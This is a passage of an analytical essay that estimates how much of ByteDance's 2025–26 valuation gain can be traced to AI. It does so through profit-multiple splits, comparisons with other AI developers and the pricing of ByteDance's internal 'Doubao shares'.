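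These tests probably exaggerate the effect on total revenue. Advertisers have limited budgets, so some of what they spend on users with the new model may simply be diverted from users with the old one. Engineers are also more likely to publish their successes than their failures. But ByteDance makes many improvements that it never publishes, and a dozen gains of 1% would compound to about 13%. The published results show that ranking AI contributes to growth, but not whether it accounted for a tenth or half of the 30%.

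Shopping depends on the same technology, because Douyin still sells mostly by showing people things they weren't looking for. It has tried to build a conventional online mall where people search for what they want, and attributes 40 to 50% of its GMV to it. But former employees told 36Kr that only about 10% came from people who searched in the mall without a video or live stream sending them there.

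There is much less evidence about AI that makes adverts. A promotional article, 中华网's *掀起兴趣消费热潮！TikTok Shop 美区年中促首周喜迎开门红* (2026), credits AI-generated content with raising sales of some products by more than 150% during an American promotion. It doesn't explain how TikTok Shop separated the effect of the content from the effect of the promotion, which took place during a busy summer of sport and holidays. The figure is therefore not a useful estimate of how much generated adverts help, though they could help small merchants who can't afford to film their own.

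Doubao added very little to ByteDance's shopping sales. ByteDance let people buy Douyin products inside Doubao from May 2026, and displayed the feature prominently before the June shopping festival. Doubao's sales during the festival were about CNY 100 million, according to 36Kr. Douyin sells that much in about 12 minutes at its average rate for 2025.

Hoogewerf's "almost all" claim is easier to defend if "AI" includes ranking models, since they help sell nearly everything on Douyin and TikTok. But ranking models also did this in 2024, when Hurun attributed an equally large percentage gain in Zhang's fortune to ByteDance's revenue.

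## How much of the gain can be traced to AI?

If AI means assistants, models and cloud services, it can probably explain up to about half of the rise in ByteDance's value. It explains almost all of the rise only under certain assumptions, such as that without AI, ByteDance would have lost favour with investors as Tencent did.

Hurun's figures imply that ByteDance's value rose from $325 billion to $491 billion in a year, a gain of $166 billion, or 51%. If "almost all" of the gain means nine tenths, AI has to account for about $150 billion.

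### Profit growth or a higher multiple?

A company's valuation can rise because its profit grows or because investors pay a higher multiple of that profit. A company that earns $10 billion and is valued at ten times its profit is worth $100 billion. Its valuation can reach $120 billion if profit rises to $12 billion at the same multiple, or if the multiple rises to twelve at the same profit. An AI business that loses money can't raise its parent company's profit, so it can only add value by raising the multiple.

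ByteDance earned $33 billion in 2024 and $42 billion in 2025, the last full years before Hurun's two snapshot dates. Profit therefore grew by 27%, and the rise in value splits like this:

1.51 = 1.27 × 1.19

The multiple rose from 9.8 to 11.7. Profit growth at the old multiple accounts for $88 billion of the gain, and the higher multiple accounts for the other $78 billion. The older businesses must have earned the extra profit, because Doubao and the Seed research division cost far more than they brought in. Even if AI were the only reason for the higher multiple, it would explain only 47% of the gain.

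Profit in the first half of 2026 gives the opposite answer. It was down by a single-digit percentage from a year earlier, as The Information reported. With a fall of 5%, the split becomes:

1.51 = 0.95 × 1.59

Now the whole gain comes from a higher multiple, and AI could in principle explain all of it.

The answer reverses because AI spending reduced profit in 2026 while sales kept growing. If buyers treat that spending as temporary and keep paying the same price for the shares, the price-to-profit multiple rises even though nobody has become more optimistic. Revenue is a steadier measure because it grew by about 30% in both periods. Using revenue instead of profit gives 1.51 = 1.30 × 1.16, which is close to the split for 2025.

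The 2025 profit also fits better with what buyers knew. Hurun had settled on its CNY 3.3 trillion valuation by 25 June 2026, before the half-year ended, and the fall in profit became public only in September.

The table repeats the calculation for ByteDance's own buyback price, which rose 20% between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. The revenue "multiple" is valuation divided by revenue.

| Measure | Growth | Change in multiple, Hurun's valuations | Change in multiple, buyback prices |
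|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, 2025 | +27% | +19% | −5% |
| Profit, first half of 2026 | −5% | +59% | +27% |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | +30% | +16% | −7% |

At the buyback prices, ByteDance became slightly cheaper relative to its sales and its 2025 profit. AI therefore did not add to the gain by raising these multiples, though it may have kept them from falling further.

The multiple can also rise for reasons other than AI. Investors pay more for the same profit when they see less risk, and the TikTok settlement removed a large risk. When Bloomberg cut its risk discount on ByteDance from 25% to 10%, its estimate rose by a factor of 1.20, almost the same as the 1.19 in the first calculation. Hurun's multiple would also have risen if Hurun had switched from a buyback price in 2025 to a secondary price in 2026.

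### Were listed companies revalued too?

Greater investor enthusiasm for large internet companies in general doesn't explain ByteDance's higher multiple in the year to September 2026, so the rise needs an explanation specific to the company. A better outlook for Chinese technology shares did help lift its buyback price in March 2025, according to The Standard.

Pony Ma's fortune dropped 26% in renminbi, or 21% in dollars, which Hurun attributed to Tencent's falling share price. Much of that fall seems to have come after the spring of 2026, when Hu put Tencent's value at $650 billion. The CNY 3.2 trillion that Hoogewerf cited in October is about $476 billion.

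Alibaba also has a large AI business, but in the spring Hu put Alibaba's value at about $300 billion, no higher than at the start of September 2025. Meta was worth about $1.7 trillion in September 2026, according to 信報財經新聞, down from a little over $1.8 trillion a year earlier. Its revenue had grown by 30%, so investors were paying less for each dollar of sales.

Kuaishou, which owns Kling, has the business most like ByteDance's. Kling's revenue more than quadrupled in a year to over CNY 650 million in the first quarter of 2026. In May, Kuaishou's board was considering a reorganisation of Kling that might bring in outside investors, as 字母榜 (2026) reports in *豆包的下一步是拆分吗？*, an article on whether ByteDance might separate Doubao. Kuaishou needed money for servers, and it may also have thought that its share price did not fully reflect Kling's value.

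So a strong AI business was not enough to raise an internet company's value. The big gains went to specialists such as DeepSeek and to suppliers of chips and optical parts. Changes in value also varied among unlisted companies. Dou reports that in Hurun's June index, the financial technology company Ant was unchanged at CNY 592 billion, while Shein and ByteDance rose.

Most of ByteDance's gain was therefore specific to the company. That is consistent with Hoogewerf's explanation, but also with faster sales growth, the TikTok settlement or a change in how Hurun priced the shares. The comparison also slightly favors ByteDance, because the listed companies' prices change every day, whereas Hurun's valuation of ByteDance was at least two months old on the snapshot date. If buyers had started offering less for ByteDance shares over the summer, Hurun's valuation would not have reflected it.

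### Could the AI business be worth $150 billion?

Another way to test the claim is to estimate the AI business's value by comparing it with other AI developers. Hurun valued DeepSeek, which also makes language models and a popular Chinese assistant, at $50 billion in June 2026. To explain $150 billion of ByteDance's gain, its AI business would have had to grow in value by three times that amount in one year.

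A comparison with Zhipu, which is listed, seems to give a smaller figure. Its two founders on the rich list have a combined CNY 67 billion, or about $10 billion. The company is presumably worth more than that, but it would need to be worth many times as much to change this conclusion.

American developers have far higher valuations and revenue. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) puts the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion, against $4 billion for ByteDance's AI business. In June, Hurun valued the two companies at CNY 12.4 trillion ($1.8 trillion), about 17 times that revenue. At the same ratio, ByteDance's AI business would be worth about $70 billion.

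That calculation uses a November revenue estimate with a June valuation. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $71 billion at an annual rate. Using that figure raises the ratio of valuation to revenue to 26 and the value of ByteDance's AI business to $103 billion. But OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field, and Zhang doesn't expect to catch up with them before 2029, so investors would probably value ByteDance's AI business at a lower ratio.

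A more generous estimate prices ByteDance's video generation separately. At the multiple that investors paid for Kling, Seedance would be worth about $64 billion. Adding a DeepSeek-sized $50 billion for the language models and Doubao gives $114 billion. (Doubao has more than three times as many users as DeepSeek's app, so $50 billion may be too low for that part.)

| Comparison | Value of ByteDance's AI business ($ billion) | Share of the $166 billion gain, starting from zero |
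|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 50 | 30% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, November revenue | 70 | 42% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, May revenue | 103 | 62% |
| DeepSeek plus Seedance at Kling's multiple | 114 | 69% |

The last column overstates AI's share of the gain because it assumes that the AI business was worth nothing in September 2025. The Standard reported that SoftBank had included Doubao's potential in its valuation of ByteDance as early as December 2024. If the AI business was already worth $30 billion in September 2025, it accounts for 51% of the gain under the highest estimate, instead of 69%.

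The AI business also adds to ByteDance's value only if it is worth more than ByteDance spends on it. Hu reports that the company planned to invest about CNY 160 billion in 2026, including CNY 85 billion (nearly $13 billion) for AI chips and related equipment. Buying this equipment doesn't add its full price to ByteDance's value, because the company gives up cash to get it.

### Valuations of ByteDance by parts

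In October 2026, an anonymous table circulated in China that divided ByteDance into 19 businesses and gave a total value of CNY 13.8 trillion. 席春迎 and 李靖 (2026) added up the entries in *如果字节跳动今天上市，究竟能值多少钱？* and got CNY 13.4 trillion, or about $2 trillion. They reject the table mainly because it counts the same value several times. It lists Douyin's audience, advertising and shopping separately, although all three rely on the same users and recommendation system, and it does much the same with Doubao, the Seed models and Volcano Engine.

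The table listed Anew Labs, ByteDance's AI drug-discovery business, at CNY 50 billion. Investors had already put money into Anew in September 2026 at a much lower valuation of $1.5 billion, or about CNY 10 billion.

席 and 李 think ByteDance would be worth $700 billion to $900 billion if it were listed. They divide it into a mature core (Douyin, TikTok and advertising), growing businesses such as shopping and office software, and an AI "option" that might or might not become very valuable. They don't value the three separately, so we can't tell from their estimate how much of the total comes from AI. They also say ByteDance could pass $1 trillion if AI became a second source of profit, which implies that they don't count it as one yet.

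Hu's spring analysis also gives no separate figure for AI. Hu ranks Douyin and TikTok as the most important parts of the valuation and describes Doubao as a fast-rising star that supports the premium. This is consistent with AI adding to the price investors pay, but not with AI accounting for most of it.

### ByteDance's own price for its AI business

Before the November 2026 letter to shareholders, ByteDance's AI staff had a form of AI tracking shares, known internally as "Doubao shares". According to Jiemian's *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"*, the scheme shields their returns from the performance of the rest of the company. ByteDance sets the shares' price, which gives a rare view of how it values its AI business separately.

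The first Doubao shares were granted at $10 each. The Standard's *ByteDance hikes Doubao virtual share price nearly 15pc to boost AI talent* gives the later prices, and 字母榜 and ifeng's *字节调整豆包股价格至17.02美元，并开启现金兑换豆包股窗口* (2026) compares them with the prices of ordinary staff options.

| Date | AI tracking share ($) | Ordinary share or option ($) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Not reported | 200.41 |
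| April 2026 | 13.08 | 229.50 |
| June 2026 | 14.85 | 235.50 |
| August 2026 | 17.02 | Not reported |
| October 2026 | Not reported | 241.35 |

ifeng concludes that the AI shares are rising about twice as fast as the options, but it compares different periods. Between April and June, for which both prices are known, the AI shares rose 13.5% and the options 2.6%, so the AI shares rose about five times as fast.

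This is good evidence for Hoogewerf's explanation, at least after April. ByteDance's ordinary price rose by only 5% between April and October, which added about $20 billion to the value of the whole company. The AI price rose 30% between April and August. If the AI business was worth $65 billion in April, a plausible 17% of ByteDance's value at the time, that rise would account for the entire $20 billion.

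It works less well for the whole year. If the AI business was worth $65 billion at $13.08 a share, it was worth about $50 billion at the $10 grant price and $85 billion in August. That $35 billion rise would be about half of the roughly $68 billion that ByteDance as a whole gained at its own prices between the two autumns. The date of the $10 price is uncertain. If ByteDance set it well before October 2025, some of the $35 billion belongs to an earlier period.

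ByteDance also has a reason to keep raising the price of its AI shares, since it uses them to attract and keep researchers. But some staff can exchange part of their cash pay for these shares, up to 20 or 30% of their total package in the cases ifeng describes, and a price that looked too high would discourage them from doing so.

The planned issue of 300 million AI tracking shares gives another rough check on the AI business's value. If they are the same kind of share as those priced at $17.02, they would be worth $5.1 billion. The whole AI business would then be worth $102 billion if they represent 5% of it, or $51 billion if they represent 10%. For the business to be worth $150 billion, they would have to represent only 3.4% of it, a small stake for the people building it.

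### The case for Hurun

Investors pay for future income, so a business can add a lot to a company's value before it earns much. AI also changed more than any other part of ByteDance during the year. Doubao's audience more than doubled and sales of AI models and video multiplied, while growth slowed in most of the older Chinese businesses.

Investors might also doubt how long the video business can keep growing. Chen Yan, a QuestMobile analyst quoted by Space Daily in February 2026, said ByteDance needed to find "the next generation of productivity" because TikTok had so many users that strong growth was getting harder. An investor who agreed would see AI as the reason to hold the shares for another ten years, even if advertising produced nearly all of the current profit.

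Tencent's fall provides a better argument. The first calculation assumed that ByteDance without AI would have kept its old profit multiple. But if Tencent's profits held steady, its multiple fell by 21% in dollars. Had ByteDance's multiple fallen by as much while its profit grew 27%, the company's value would have hardly changed:

1.27 × 0.79 = 1.00

On this view, profit growth only offset a bad year for Chinese internet shares, so something else must explain the entire $166 billion, and AI is an obvious candidate. Hoogewerf would then be right, even though ByteDance's older businesses earned much more than before.

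This argument has two weaknesses. Tencent has AI businesses too, so its shares don't show what happens to an internet company without AI. And ByteDance may have escaped the fall because its shares aren't listed. Most of the reported deals took place before the summer, and by November ByteDance was offering a valuation of $400 billion.

### The case against

Hurun values ByteDance at $491 billion, less than twelve times its 2025 profit, which is low enough that investors may not have been paying for AI at all. 席 and 李 think 18 to 22 times profit would be reasonable for a listed ByteDance, and 18 times its 2025 profit would be $756 billion. Their range includes something for AI, but the gap is large enough that a buyer could have valued Doubao and Seedance at nothing and still thought the shares were cheap.

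By that account, ByteDance was cheap in 2025 because people feared a TikTok ban, distrusted its unpublished figures and couldn't easily sell the shares. The price rose as fear of a ban eased. Wallstreetcn's *ByteDance's new valuation is $550 billion!* (2026) attributes General Atlantic's February asking price to expected yearly profits of $48 billion and reduced uncertainty about TikTok in the United States. 钛媒体's later account of the same sale gives both reasons and adds growing excitement about AI. All three probably played a part.

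钛媒体 also expects AI to remain a cost for years, and describes ByteDance's $400 billion buyback valuation as a price for TikTok's steady cash plus a distant AI option. Such an option can be worth a lot, but its value depends on income that may start around 2030, and small changes in investors' assumptions could greatly change the estimate. The option could explain most of ByteDance's gain only if buyers became far more confident about that income within a year, while Zhang was telling his staff that they were behind.

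The size of the AI business is the harder objection to answer. AI could account for the entire rise in the multiple, but the value attributed to it must still be a believable price for Doubao, the models and the cloud services. An increase of $150 billion is more than any of the comparisons with other developers supports, and it would be 37 times the yearly revenue of about $4 billion that Stanciuc reports. That ratio is higher than the ones Hurun's valuations imply for OpenAI and Anthropic.

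### If AI includes advertising technology

All of these estimates define AI narrowly, as assistants, models and cloud services. A broader definition would include the ranking models that choose videos and adverts on Douyin and TikTok, so some of the growth in ordinary profit would also count as coming from AI.

ByteDance's published tests don't show what share of its growth came from better ranking, so the contribution of ranking models to the gain is unclear. If that share was between a tenth and a half, they account for $9 billion to $44 billion of the $88 billion that came from profit growth in 2025. Adding the whole $78 billion from the higher multiple, which assumes the TikTok settlement contributed none of it, gives $87 billion to $122 billion, or 52% to 73% of the gain. That is a larger share than under the narrow meaning of AI, but still not "almost all".

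Crediting AI with all of Douyin's and TikTok's profit would overstate its part in the gain, even though neither app would work without recommendations. Both apps already had good ranking models in September 2025, and Hurun's valuation for that date included the profit those models produced. Only improvements made or expected since then can explain why ByteDance was worth more a year later.
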